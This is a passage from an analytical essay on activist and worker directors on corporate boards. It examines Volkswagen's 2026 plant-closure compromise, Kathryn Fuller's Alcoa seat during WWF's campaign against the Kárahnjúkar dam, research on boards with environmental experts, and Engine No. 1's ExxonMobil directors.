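Management tried again eight weeks later. Murphy (2026), in *Wie VW in letzter Minute einen Kompromiss fand* ("How VW found a compromise at the last minute"), reports that on 1 September the executives adopted a plan to close five plants and cut another 60,000 jobs. If the supervisory board refused, they would ask shareholders to approve the plan at a special meeting instead. German company law allows this but requires three quarters of the votes cast. Porsche SE had slightly more than half of all votes, so it would have needed other shareholders'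 support.

Blume would have preferred a compromise. In Murphy's account, Manfred Döss, the executive in charge of legal affairs and a confidant of the Porsche and Piëch families, argued successfully for the hard line. The families had complained for years that others held 12 of the 20 votes. Daniela Cavallo, who had succeeded Osterloh as head of the works council, had just told staff meetings that no plant could close.

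That evening Hans Dieter Pötsch, the chairman of the supervisory board, invited Blume, Cavallo, the IG Metall leader Christiane Benner and Olaf Lies, the premier of Lower Saxony, to talks. Pötsch needed the workers' and the state's votes, so, unlike the Post Office's managers, he could not settle the matter without the union's directors. Two days later the supervisory board unanimously approved a revised plan.

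| | Plan reported in June and July | Executives' plan, 1 September | Board decision, 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further job cuts | about 50,000 | 60,000 | about 50,000 |
| German plants | four to close | five to close | four with no secure production after dates from 2031 to 2034; other uses to be explored |
| Company structure | car and component businesses split off | core brand split off | executives to develop a new structure |

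The workers saved a plant and 10,000 jobs compared with the plan of 1 September, but no jobs compared with the plan that had failed in July. Management may have raised its demands so that it could later drop some of them, though Murphy does not say so.

The workers did better on the company's structure, since the plan no longer included the split. It is less clear what they won on the plants. Volkswagen said that it could not "currently" secure a competitive allocation of production for Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm, and that it would draw up a plan for its European factories by the end of June 2027. IG Metall (2026) told members in a leaflet that the board had not decided on any closures, but ABC News' *Volkswagen board approves cutting 50,000 more jobs and ending production* (2026) reported that car production at the four plants would end.

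A leaked document supports the second reading. Vimal (2026) describes a management paper, prepared for the September vote, under which production would end at Emden and Zwickau in 2031, at Hanover in 2032 and at Neckarsulm in 2034. The board's decision covers the same plants and span of years. All these dates fall after the promise made in 2024 expires. So the workers prevented a formal decision to close the plants and gained time to look for alternatives, but they did not get new models for any of the plants.

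### The price of the compromise

The board also agreed to give up some of its powers. Only decisions of major importance for the whole group will need its approval, and the financial thresholds will rise to the level usual at other large German companies. Amann, Steitz and Dey point out in *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan* that this reduces the influence of a body on which the unions and Lower Saxony hold a majority. Volkswagen's shares rose 7.9 per cent that day, mostly because investors were relieved that the two sides had avoided an open conflict.

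This is a quiet form of backlash. The families could not take away the workers' seats, which federal law guarantees, but they could reduce the number of questions on which those seats matter. The workers' directors voted for the change. They still have the two-thirds rule for new and relocated plants, which only parliament can repeal.

They agreed because the shareholders' meeting was a serious threat and the company was in trouble. Its profit after tax had fallen by 30 per cent in the first half of the year, and Murphy found that all sides accepted that costs were out of control. Worker directors also have a duty to the company, and bankrupting it would not protect jobs. Nothing suggests that anyone bought Cavallo as Hartz had bought Volkert. She had opposed the plan in public all summer and accepted it when the alternative looked worse.

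Commentators were more critical. *VW-Arbeitnehmer geben viel preis* (2026), by the German news channel ntv, concluded that the workers had given up a lot and that Blume had won. The World Socialist Web Site's *Volkswagen supervisory board rubber-stamps 50,000 more job cuts in secret deal* (2026) accused a handful of well-paid union officials of accepting every demand without asking their members. The site has long attacked the leaders of big unions, so its criticism is weak evidence of what Volkswagen workers think. Its claim that the officials accepted every demand is wrong, because the executives had wanted to close plants outright. Its complaint about secrecy is fairer, because five people worked out much of the deal in private, though more than 40,000 people work at the four plants.

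The state's position was also more complicated than the alliance of 12 votes implies. Emden and Hanover are in Lower Saxony, but Zwickau and Neckarsulm are in other states, whose voters cannot remove Lies from office. He has not openly traded one plant for another, but his government did put its own money behind a different site in Lower Saxony. Four days after the board vote, Volkswagen (2026) announced an agreement on the possible sale of the Osnabrück plant to the investment firm Aurelius and the state, which plan to start with an air defence project there. If the sale saves most of the jobs, as the parties intend, the state will have saved them more as a buyer than as a director.

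### Back to the bargaining table

The dispute soon moved to collective bargaining, where board votes count for less. At the end of September, while union and company negotiators were discussing the promises of 2024, news broke that Volkswagen was cancelling ten collective agreements from the end of the year, including those on pay and general working conditions. Walsroder Zeitung's *Streiks ab Januar bei VW?* quotes Thorsten Gröger, IG Metall's chief negotiator, as calling this a nasty foul against the workforce. He gave the company until the end of October to withdraw the cancellations, and the union began to prepare for a strike.

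Talks opened in Emden on 24 November and broke up after about an hour and a half. Management wants no pay rises in 2027 and 2028, lower bonuses, changes to the 35-hour week and another 12,000 job cuts in Germany. The union wants a 5 per cent pay rise. The two sides are meeting in towns whose plants are under threat, as the union requested. The next round is due in Zwickau on 15 December.

Volkswagen wants to finish the talks before the end of the year. On 4 December, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kein Weihnachtswunder in Sicht* ("No Christmas miracle in sight") reported that the union thought this unrealistic and had proposed a third round on 7 January. By then the ban on strikes will have expired for the more than 120,000 employees covered by the agreements. They include the workers at Emden, Hanover and Zwickau, but not those at Neckarsulm, which belongs to Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. According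 to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Kriselnder Autobauer aus Wolfsburg*, Blume wants to settle the future of all four plants by the summer of 2027.

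## Alcoa: the head of a conservation group and the Iceland dam

In November 2001 Alcoa, an American company that was then the world's largest aluminium producer, announced that Kathryn Fuller would join its board. Fuller was a lawyer who had run the American arm of the conservation group WWF since 1989. Alcoa chose her itself, whereas Volkswagen's executives have to negotiate with worker directors they did not choose. By the summer of 2002 WWF was campaigning against a smelter that Alcoa wanted to build in Iceland, and Fuller, as a director, had a vote on the project.

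### The invitation and the money

Alain Belda, Alcoa's chairman and chief executive, said Fuller would help the company bring "environmental excellence" into its decisions, according to 3BL Media. At least one board member must have known her already. Franklin Thomas, Alcoa's lead director, was president of the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, until 1996, and Fuller had been a trustee there since 1994, according to Powerbase's *Kathryn Fuller*. Alcoa's *2003 Notice of Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2003) also lists Belda as a Ford Foundation director.

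Alcoa was also giving WWF money. In March 2002 the Alcoa Foundation (2002), the company's charitable arm, announced more than $2.7 million in grants over several years to environmental groups. WWF's share helped train conservationists from Brazil, China and four other countries. Another recipient was the Student Conservation Association, where Fuller was also a director.

Fuller's critics believed that the company's donations to WWF and her seat on Alcoa's board were connected. The Independent's *Wildlife donor linked to bird threat* reported in February 2003 that Alcoa belonged to a "corporate club" of companies that had each given WWF's American arm $1 million or more, and that Alcoa had given Fuller a board seat "in return". Powerbase, a website hostile to corporate lobbying, also calls it an exchange but relies on the same article. Fuller told the environmental magazine Grist in 2004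 that WWF had received Alcoa Foundation grants before she joined the board, and that both organisations had thoroughly examined whether the funding should continue.

The accusation is odd as stated, because Alcoa supplied both the money and the board seat. More plausibly, Alcoa gave both in exchange for the use of WWF's good name. Fuller's point about the timing does not rule that out, since a company can fund a charity first and invite its president onto the board later.

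WWF probably did not need the money badly. According to Alcoa's *Proxy Statement* (2004), neither the company nor its foundation had given any charity run by one of its directors more than $250,000 or 2 per cent of the charity's revenue, whichever was greater, in any of the previous three years. A charity with an income of $100 million could have received up to $2 million a year under that limit, so the statement does not rule out a gift of $1 million. But losing 2 per cent of its income would not have done WWF severe damage. Leon Sullivan's training organisation depended much more on corporate donors.

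Fuller also had a personal stake in Alcoa. The company paid its outside directors $150,000 a year and required them to put half of it into Alcoa stock, which they had to keep until they left the board. She sat on the board's Public Issues Committee, which oversaw Alcoa's charitable giving. This was an awkward position for the president of a charity that Alcoa funded, even if she took no part in decisions about WWF.

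### The dam at Kárahnjúkar

Aluminium smelters use a lot of electricity, and Iceland could offer it cheaply. Landsvirkjun, the national power company, planned to dam rivers in the eastern highlands at Kárahnjúkar and sell the power to an Alcoa smelter on the coast. International Rivers (2003), a group that campaigns against large dams, counted nine dams, three reservoirs and a 690-megawatt power station in the plan. The tallest dam would be 190 metres high.

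The water would cover part of the Dimmugljúfur canyon and land used by reindeer and geese. The Independent reported that the reservoir would flood the nesting areas of 7,600 pink-footed geese, an eighth of those that wintered in Britain. In *Spewing out yet more aluminum*, Gitlitz (2002) circulated a news report in which WWF said the project would affect wildlife and plants across 3,000 square kilometres, about 3 per cent of Iceland.

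Iceland's Planning Agency ruled in 2001 that the dam's benefits did not outweigh the risk of "irreversible" harm. The environment minister overturned that decision that December, as Smithsonian magazine's *Iceland Be Dammed* recounts. Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian company that had planned to build the smelter, pulled out in early 2002 after heavy criticism from environmental groups, and Alcoa took over.

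The project also had serious arguments in its favour. Nordic Labour Journal's *Aluminium, Jobs and Environment* reported that the plant would create 450 to 600 jobs in a district of 10,000 to 15,000 people whose population was falling. The Ecologist's *Damned Nation* quotes a supporter who said that smelting the same amount of aluminium with coal power, for example in Australia, would produce ten times the greenhouse gases. Fuller may have had some sympathy with this argument, since she told Grist that if she could impose one environmental reform, it would be binding cuts in carbon dioxide. But Julian Woolford of WWF's Arctic programme said there was enough hydroelectric and geothermal power near Reykjavik, in the west, to run a new smelter without touching the highlands.

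WWF wanted the Icelandic government to make the area a national park instead, and offered to commission the first study for one. It cited a Gallup poll in which 65 per cent of Icelanders supported a park in the eastern highlands.

### Fuller abstains

In June 2002 WWF International, the movement's headquarters in Switzerland, called on Alcoa to withdraw. Its press release, which survives in the forum post *fight for nature´s right*, said that Alcoa's board would make a final decision on 11 July and that Fuller had raised WWF's opposition with the company "at the highest level". On 19 July Alcoa signed a memorandum with the Icelandic government to go ahead with the plans.

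The following February, The Independent reported that Fuller had abstained when the board voted, but it did not give the date of the vote. Claude Martin, the head of WWF International, reportedly suggested that she leave Alcoa's board, and she refused. She argued that staying gave WWF some influence over what Alcoa did elsewhere, since you can "steer the ship if you're on the bridge". Animal People's *WWF splits over links to corporations* (2003) and other critical publications soon repeated the story, but they seem to have taken it from The Independent, so the evidence for the abstention comes from one newspaper.

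Fuller had some good reasons to abstain. She was one of about ten directors and could not have stopped the project alone, but a vote against it might have made her colleagues less willing to listen to her about other mines and smelters. She also ran part of an organisation that was campaigning against the project, and such a conflict of interest is a normal reason for a director to stay out of a vote. And she owed her duty to Alcoa, which stood to gain a modern smelter with cheap power.

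The conflict of interest is not a very convincing defence, though, if she had already argued WWF's case to the company's leaders, according to the press release. Her duty to Alcoa did not require her to stay neutral either, since a director can vote against a project that she honestly believes will hurt the company. Fuller could have argued that the dam would. Norsk Hydro had just decided to leave. Alcoa advertised its place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with good environmental and social records, and the dam would damage the reputation behind that listing. Gitlitz also quotes a Deutsche Bank report forecasting a surplus of aluminium until 2004.

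A vote against the smelter would probably have done Fuller little harm. Sullivan openly opposed the whole General Motors board over South Africa and kept his seat, and Chrysler's union directors often cast the only vote against management. Fuller's abstention became public, so discretion did not protect her. If she had voted no, WWF's members would have learned from the same leak that she was independent of the company.

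### The row inside WWF

The backlash against Fuller came from her own movement. Alcoa's management had no objection to her, and the company nominated her for another three years in its proxy statement of 20 February 2003, four days after the article appeared.

The Independent described angry exchanges between Fuller and Martin and dissent among WWF's British staff. WWF executives in Britain and Geneva admitted it was their most serious crisis yet over links with big business. WWF's own staff and executives had good reason to protect its reputation, so their complaints are good evidence that it lost some trust because of the board seat. Mines and Communities' *London Calling* (2003) remarked that nobody could steer two ships at once when they were on a collision course, but its author had long objected to WWF's deals with companies.

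Martin believed in working with industry. He told The Independent that "waving your fist in the air" achieved nothing. WWF had partnerships with the cement maker Lafarge and the bank HSBC, which also angered other environmentalists. He was apparently objecting to Fuller's place on Alcoa's board after the vote, not to WWF's contact with companies.

He could not make her leave, and WWF's American arm does not seem to have turned against her. She ran it until 2005, and WWF's *Kathryn S. Fuller* calls her a "Board Director Emerita". Her seat on Alcoa's board did not stop WWF from campaigning against the dam either. In March 2003 its Arctic programme joined 120 groups in asking banks not to finance the project. Fuller later pointed out in Grist that WWF had strongly opposed the dam while she was president. That was true, but it meant WWF was publicly asking Alcoa to give up a project that WWF's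 own American president had declined to vote against.

### What Alcoa built, and what it changed

The campaign failed. DW's *Controversial Hydroelectric Project Divides Iceland* reported that the protests had not stopped the dam project, which it priced at $3 billion. The smelter's planned capacity grew from 295,000 tonnes of aluminium a year in the July 2002 agreement to 322,000 in Alcoa's *2002 Sustainability Report*. The smelter opened in 2007 and was the company's first new one in two decades.

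In that report, Alcoa also defended the project's environmental record, saying that the smelter would discharge no process water into the fjord and that the reservoir was small for the electricity it would provide. These may have been improvements on older smelters, but nothing connects them to Fuller, and they did not address WWF's objection to flooding the highlands.

Fuller's best claim to influence is her seat on the Public Issues Committee, which Alcoa set up in 2002, the year she joined the board. The committee reviewed the company's reporting on social and environmental matters, and by 2004 it was approving sustainability policies, according to Alcoa. In early 2003 Fuller was one of its five members, and Judith Gueron, who ran a social research organisation, chaired it. The committee gave an environmentalist a regular place to ask questions, but it is not known to have made Alcoa drop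 or redesign anything at her request.

Alcoa reported that by the end of 2003 it had cut its water use by 16 per cent and its landfilled waste by 44 per cent since 2000, and its greenhouse gas emissions by 25 per cent since 1990. Fuller told Grist that the company was making substantial progress towards its targets. But Alcoa had published those targets in 2000, before she arrived, and had joined the Dow Jones index in 2001.

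Fuller was most clearly involved in Juruti, a bauxite mine in the Brazilian Amazon. In a profile that Powerbase quotes, Alcoa said that she and two other directors had directly supervised the mine's policies on the environment and on relations with local people. Alcoa described this as part of the committee's oversight of matters that could affect the company's reputation. Powerbase says that the mine would strip 150 hectares of rainforest a year and that people accused it of contaminating water. Fuller may have made the mine less harmful, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing what managers had first proposed.

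Fuller remained an Alcoa director until 2021, when she did not stand for re-election, according to Alcoa's *Proxy Statement* for that year. There is too little record of her views on Alcoa before she joined to call her a captured director with confidence. Still, the case fits Selznick's formal co-optation rather well. Alcoa gained a respected environmentalist it could mention when people criticised its mines, and it went ahead with the smelter that her organisation most wanted to stop.

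### Environmental experts on other boards

Fuller's case could be unusual. Researchers who have looked at many more companies mostly find that those with environmental experts on the board do better on environmental measures. However, very few of these experts lead a campaigning organisation, and a company may appoint them because it is already becoming cleaner.

In *Exceptional boards*, Walls and Hoffman (2012) studied 294 large American companies in manufacturing and primary industries, such as mining, between 2000 and 2008. They scored each board's environmental experience by adding up its directors' years in environmental jobs and on environmental board committees, their environmental awards, and their roles in groups such as charities. The outcome measure was each company's rating from the research firm KLD, minus the industry average. KLD gave companies credit for up to six kinds of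 good practice, such as preventing pollution or using recycled materials.

Companies whose boards had more experience received higher ratings the following year. An extra 13 points of board experience, about one standard deviation, was associated with a rating roughly 0.2 points higher on a six-point scale, a noticeable but modest difference. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, so the result does not simply reflect a lasting difference between clean and dirty companies.

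But a company might appoint an environmentalist and start a recycling programme as parts of one plan to become greener, and the study could not fully separate the effect of the appointment from that of the rest of the plan. Because the experience score includes years on environmental committees, a company that sets up such a committee can raise its score every year without appointing anyone new. KLD also gave credit for environmental reporting, which a company can improve without polluting less.

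*Do Board Expertise and Networked Boards Affect Environmental Performance?* (Homroy and Slechten, 2017) used a harder measure, the greenhouse gas emissions that 274 large British companies reported to a European register between 2006 and 2014. Emissions were lower at companies that had at least one outside director with environmental experience, particularly if that director sat on a board committee for environmental issues. These companies also spent more on equipment and research, so the directors may have encouraged investment in cleaner technology.

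Homroy and Slechten recognised that the direction of cause was uncertain. Environmental experts might accept seats only at clean companies, to protect their reputations, which would make them look more effective than they are. Or dirty companies might need them most, which would make them look less effective. The researchers therefore used the number of suitable directors available, because a larger supply makes it easier for a company to recruit one for reasons unrelated to its emissions. If emissions still fall after such appointments, the directors probably deserve some credit.

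This is a sensible method, but it depends on the supply of experts having no other connection with emissions. Growing public concern about the climate could both produce more experts and push companies to pollute less. The study is still better evidence than a simple comparison, but it doesn't settle the question.

In *Director appointments, boardroom networks, and firm environmental performance* (2021), Chen, De Silva and Slechten studied the appointments themselves, using American data from 2000 to 2017 on board membership, together with official records of companies' toxic releases. Companies tended to appoint influential directors who had good environmental records and similar characteristics. Appointments are clearly not random, so researchers have good reason to worry about which companies choose which directors. The problem is different in studies of investor campaigns, where the campaigners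 choose the company.

Newer research agrees with the earlier studies. Kim, Marin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Board Environmental Expertise and Social Engagement*, found higher environmental scores at companies with more environmental expertise on the board, among 600 American companies from 2010 to 2015. University of Groningen's *Can boardroom environmental experts be the catalysts for environmental progress?* reports a similar link across more than 1,000 companies in 15 countries, which was stronger in countries with strict environmental laws. This suggests that experts achieve more when the law already pushes a company in their direction. Fuller had no such help in Iceland, where the minister had overruled the planning agency and the government wanted the smelter.

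The studies also measure something different from what WWF wanted. A former environmental manager who knows how to reduce a factory's emissions counts as an expert, and can often save the company money. It is much harder for an activist to get the company to abandon a profitable project. Alcoa said Icelandic hydropower would help it meet its climate targets, so a study that looked only at emissions might have counted the Kárahnjúkar project as a success.

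## ExxonMobil: three directors elected by a climate campaign

Alcoa chose Kathryn Fuller as a director, but ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, fought to keep its critics off the board. In May 2021 its shareholders rejected three of the company's candidates and elected three directors nominated by Engine No. 1, an investment firm less than six months old. The firm had argued that Exxon was not preparing for a world that would burn less oil.

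### The argument for new directors

Engine No. 1 launched on 1 December 2020 and announced within a week that it would nominate four candidates for Exxon's 12-member board. It owned about 0.02 per cent of Exxon's shares, so it needed almost all of its votes to come from other investors.

Charlie Penner, who led the campaign, began with Exxon's finances. The company's market value had halved in ten years, while its net debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion (Van Wert 2021, *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil*). In November 2020 Exxon had announced $20 billion of write-offs and 14,000 job cuts. Penner also complained that none of the independent directors had worked in the oil industry and so were in no position to challenge the executives.

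The climate argument followed from the financial one. Engine No. 1 estimated that Exxon was investing in oil and gas that would be profitable only above $87 a barrel, while its rivals could break even at $47 to $60. If governments forced down the use of fossil fuels, Exxon's expensive reserves would be among the first to become worthless. Yet the company planned to spend $3 billion on hydrogen and carbon capture over five years, or 2.4 per cent of its investment budget.

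This argument suited American law, since a director could accept all of it without putting the climate ahead of Exxon's shareholders. But it did not necessarily lead to a greener company. Penner told Van Wert that instead of staying on its current course, Exxon could either try to become relevant in a changing energy industry, which he thought extremely hard, or spend less on new oil and return the cash to shareholders. An investor who wanted only the second option could vote for Engine No. 1 without wanting Exxon to build wind farms.

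### Borrowed votes

Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, and its lead independent director, Kenneth Frazier, spoke to Engine No. 1 by video in January 2021. They said its nominees were not qualified, and Penner insisted on all four, according to The New York Times' *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge Fund* (2021). Exxon then appointed three new directors of its own choosing. That satisfied D.E. Shaw, a much larger hedge fund that had also been asking for changes, and for a few weeks Exxon seemed to have won.

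Penner already had the support of CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, which owned more than $300 million of Exxon stock. Other big public pension funds in California and New York joined in the spring. But the contest depended on BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three firms that invest other people's savings, mostly in funds that track a stock index. Together they controlled about 21 per cent of Exxon's shares. Since owners of only 72 per cent of the shares voted, the three firms cast nearly 30 per cent of the votes.

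BlackRock and Vanguard were unlikely allies for a climate campaign, having supported fewer than 5 per cent of shareholder proposals on environmental, social and governance questions between 2015 and 2019. Penner therefore presented the contest to them as a matter of good management, arguing that Exxon had lost its investors a great deal of money, did not intend to change, and would not let them talk to the independent directors.

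Other votes at the same meeting suggest this was shrewd. A proposal for a report on Exxon's climate lobbying won 64.2 per cent, and one for a report on how the company would cope with different climate scenarios just missed a majority with 49.4 per cent. A proposal for an audit of the company's environmental spending, which its supporters linked to greenwashing, won 5.4 per cent.

The campaign cost Engine No. 1 more than $15 million, according to a New York Times source. JUST Capital's *We Always Believed We Had a Compelling Case for Change* puts the cost at $30 million. Exxon expected to spend about $35 million more than on an ordinary annual meeting.

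Exxon paused the meeting for an hour, saying it needed time to count votes, and both sides used the break to telephone investors. The National reported that Anne Simpson of CalPERS, California's other giant pension fund, had not seen such a pause in three decades. By the end of the meeting, two of Engine No. 1's candidates had won. The third result was so close that it took another week. Sixteen people were competing for 12 seats, and Alexander Karsner, the third of the fund's candidates to win, finished about 73 million votes ahead of the best-placed loser, a margin of 2.6 per cent of the shares voted.

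### Energy executives rather than campaigners

| Candidate | Earlier career | Large asset managers in favour | Votes | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | Ran renewable fuels at Neste, a Finnish oil refiner | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street | 1.51 billion | On Exxon's slate for 2026 |
| Gregory Goff | Chief executive of Andeavor, an American oil refiner | BlackRock, Vanguard | 1.43 billion | Resigned in October 2024 |
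| Alexander Karsner | US assistant energy secretary, energy investor, strategist at Google's sister company X | BlackRock, State Street | 1.22 billion | On Exxon's slate for 2026 |
| Anders Runevad | Chief executive of Vestas, a Danish maker of wind turbines | None | 0.30 billion | Not elected |

InvestmentNews' *Exxon activist wins historic board seats* reported after the vote that Exxon had described all four nominees as unqualified. That claim was hard to defend in the case of Goff, who had run a large refining company. None of the four had led an environmental campaign. Karsner, who had represented the United States in United Nations climate negotiations, came closest. He is also a director of the charity Conservation International.

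Investors may have wanted the three directors mainly for their knowledge of the business. MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* (2021) found that relatively few of Exxon's directors had been executives in oil and gas, and suggested that this contributed to the company's defeat. The wind executive was the only one of the campaign's four nominees to lose, and the margin was very wide.

The three winners count as movement-affiliated directors only because a campaign with a climate argument put them forward. If Exxon carried on drilling, that would not prove that it had captured them, because they had never opposed drilling. Sullivan and Fraser had long records as movement leaders against which to look for a change, but Goff had spent his career selling fuel.

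### More low-carbon spending, then more oil

The day after the vote, Good (2021), in *Activist Wins Two Exxon Board Seats*, predicted no wholesale change in strategy, partly because Exxon had already moved towards several of the campaign's demands. For about a year, the campaign seemed to be achieving more than that. Exxon promised to invest $15 billion in low-carbon projects over six years, roughly four times as much per year as it had planned before the contest. It hired outsiders as chief financial officer and as head of its low-carbon business, and set a target of net zero emissions for its own operations in the Permian Basin, an oilfield in Texas and New Mexico.

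Two years after the vote, ESG Investor asked campaigners for its article *Exxon Exits* whether the new directors had made a difference. Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of investors concerned about the climate, thought they had. He said that for 20 years Exxon had refused to set even a simple target for reducing emissions and had never let investors meet the board. However, the same article reports that Exxon had agreed to interim targets for its own emissions in 2020, so the company's first step came before the directors were elected. Andrew Behar of As You Sow, a group that campaigns through shareholder proposals, objected to the choice of projects. He wanted Exxon to become an energy company, but it was spending on technologies such as carbon capture, which would let it remain an oil and gas company.

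In October 2023 Exxon announced that it would buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a big producer in the Permian. It completed the $60 billion purchase in May 2024, about three years after losing the vote. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) reports that Exxon's Permian output rose from 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the contest to 1.3 million after the deal.

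Exxon's plans for the business it enlarged by buying Pioneer will put more oil on the market. The purchase alone did not, because Pioneer's wells were already producing. ExxonMobil (2025) expects to produce about 2.5 million barrels a day in the Permian by 2030, double the 2024 figure, counting gas as the equivalent amount of oil. Exxon is aiming for 5.5 million barrels a day across the whole company, up from about 4.8 million in the third quarter of 2025.

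In the same plan, published in December 2025, Exxon cut its planned low-carbon spending for 2025 to 2030 from $30 billion to about $20 billion (Webb, 2025, *Exxon to cut low-carbon spending by a third*). The company intended to spend about the same amount on buying back its own shares in 2025 alone.

Even the smaller budget comes to more than $3 billion a year, compared with $600 million a year in the plan Engine No. 1 attacked. But some of the increase comes from a wider definition. Besides the hydrogen and carbon capture in the old budget, the new one includes biofuels, lithium, carbon materials, a range of resins and the cost of cutting Exxon's own emissions.

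### Emissions per barrel

Exxon tells its critics that it is meeting its climate targets early. In 2021 it planned to cut its greenhouse gas intensity between 2016 and 2030 by 20 to 30 per cent across the company, and by 40 to 50 per cent in oil and gas production. It also set targets for methane, which leaks from wells and pipelines, and for flaring, the burning of unwanted gas. The company says it has already met its greenhouse gas and flaring targets and expects to meet the methane target in 2026.

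Intensity means emissions per unit of output. A company that emits 25 per cent less per barrel but produces a third more barrels emits as much as before. Exxon's improvements are still worth having, particularly on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, but they do not show whether its total emissions are falling.

The targets also leave out most of the pollution that oil causes. They cover emissions from Exxon's drilling and refining and from the energy it buys (Scope 1 and 2). Emissions from burning the fuel it sells, such as petrol in a driver's car, fall under Scope 3, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls "incomparably larger". Exxon has refused to set a Scope 3 target. It could bring its whole Permian business to net zero by 2035, as it hopes to, and still sell far more fuel from there than in 2021.

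Woods argues that the world still needs affordable oil and gas, and that Exxon can help industrial customers cut their emissions by storing their carbon dioxide underground. Customers have signed up for about 9 million tonnes of storage a year, and the first project began operating in 2025. If Exxon held back its own oil, other producers might supply some of the difference. These are reasonable points about how much one company can do, but Engine No. 1 had argued that investing heavily in new oil was dangerous for Exxon itself, and the board then increased that investment.

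### What the three directors did

Little is known about what Hietala, Goff and Karsner said in the boardroom, and none of them is known to have objected to the purchase of Pioneer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote that they "rolled over", which assumes they wanted to resist. A spokesman for Engine No. 1 defended the deal, saying, "We need oil and gas in the short-term." The fund had also praised Exxon's progress in 2022, and its founder, Chris James, told the Financial Times that he had never considered himself an activist investor.

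Their colleagues trusted them with important committee posts. Goff became chairman of the audit committee, according to Reuters. Hietala sits on the audit and finance committees. Karsner is on the committee for environment, safety and public policy and the one that nominates directors. These posts gave them more access to information than most critics of a company get, and perhaps a chance to improve projects before they reached a vote. The appointments also suggest that the rest of the board did not see the three as opponents for long.

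Goff resigned in October 2024 for a reason unrelated to the climate. He had become head of Amber Energy, which had won an auction for the parent of Citgo, one of Exxon's rivals in refining, as Bloomberg Law's *Exxon’s Greg Goff Quits Board After Joining Elliott-Backed Amber* (2024) reported. ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) recommends re-electing Hietala and Karsner for another year. It includes several directors' views on the company's strategy, but not Hietala's or Karsner's.

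PRI's *Board member vote at ExxonMobil* records that in 2024 Majority Action, a group that urges investors to vote on climate grounds, recommended votes against every director, including the three elected in 2021. The group blamed the directors for weak oversight of climate policy and singled out Woods and the lead independent director, Joseph Hooley, for letting the company attack its own shareholders. New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, opposed only Woods and Hooley.

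Few investors followed the advice. Hietala won 96.7 per cent of the vote, Goff 96.4 and Karsner 95.4, while Woods won 91.6 and Hooley 87.1. Shareholders were evidently content with the three directors, for reasons that may have had little to do with the climate.

Environmental groups probably lost less trust over these seats than WWF lost over Fuller's, because the directors did not lead any of the groups and campaigners could disown them without dividing their own organisations. The tactic of electing directors lost more trust than the groups did. Behar said that Engine No. 1 had made no "discernible difference" to Exxon's handling of climate change, and supporters who had called the vote a revolution had to explain what followed.

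### Making the next contest harder

Exxon renominated the directors and did not retaliate against them, but it did act against other shareholders who wanted to press it on the climate.

In January 2024 Exxon sued in federal court in Texas over a proposal from Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, and Follow This, a Dutch shareholder group. They wanted Exxon to cut its emissions faster, including Scope 3. They withdrew the proposal soon afterward, but Exxon continued the lawsuit, citing a "responsibility to fight back" against an "extreme agenda". A judge dismissed the lawsuit in June, after Arjuna promised not to file such proposals again.

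Exxon had some reason to be impatient, since a similar proposal from Follow This had won only 11 per cent of the vote in 2023. But a proposal with so little support was no threat to the company, and once the sponsors withdrew it, Exxon no longer needed to keep it off the ballot. Continuing the lawsuit mainly warned other small investors that filing a proposal could lead to an expensive legal fight.

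The second measure concerns individual shareholders, who own about 38 per cent of Exxon's shares but mostly don't vote. In September 2025 regulators approved a programme that lets these shareholders give Exxon a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. Exxon says individuals had asked for an easier way to take part, and that they can leave the programme or override the instruction at any time.

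But they cannot give a standing instruction to vote any other way. Individuals tended to support management in 2021, so getting more of them to vote would probably have helped Exxon even without this restriction. If they owned the same proportion of the company then as now, they had about 1.5 billion shares. If the holders of another 5 per cent of those shares had voted for management's whole list, two of its candidates would have overtaken Karsner and kept him off the board. New York City's comptroller proposed adding other voting options, but the proposal won 23.5 per cent of the vote in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026).

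At that meeting shareholders also approved moving Exxon's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, where it has its headquarters. The move took effect on 1 July, the date given in dpa-AFX's *ExxonMobil To Complete Redomiciliation To Texas On July 1* (2026). The board said that Texas law offered clearer standards and more protection against abusive lawsuits. Texas also offers companies optional rules that weaken shareholders' rights. Exxon said it was not adopting these as part of the move, but a later board might. Still, the move is weaker evidence of backlash than the lawsuit, since Exxon had ordinary reasons to prefer its home state and the move came five years after the contest.

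On 7 October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revealed that it had investigated one of the campaign's allies over the 2021 vote. The ally, Climate Action 100+, is a coalition of investors that Ceres helps to run. American investors who agree to vote together must disclose their holdings and plans if they own more than 5 per cent of a company between them. *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers* (Hunter, 2026) explains that the coalition changed its rules in April 2021 so that it could draw members' attention to board elections, and then did so for Exxon's.

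The SEC found no violations, but it expressed "serious concerns" and warned that coordinated voting after such a signal could be evidence of an agreement. It also warned the big asset managers that if they joined a coalition of this kind, they could lose the right to report their holdings on a short form meant for passive investors. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes the report as part of a wider campaign against climate activism by investors. A future campaign like Engine No. 1's would need votes from the same asset managers, who now have a reason to be careful about whom they talk to.

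### Why the strategy survived

The three directors more likely agreed broadly with what Exxon was doing than kept losing votes against it. They could not redirect the company alone, since with all 12 directors attending they needed four colleagues for a majority. But a director who keeps losing can vote no, speak out or resign in protest, as Sullivan threatened to do at General Motors. Confidentiality would hide a lost vote but not a public protest, and there was none in five years.

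Engine No. 1 needed candidates whom cautious asset managers would accept, so it picked executives who understood energy and corporate finance. The same background made them likely to judge an oil project by its expected profit, and therefore less likely to restrain the company once prices rose.

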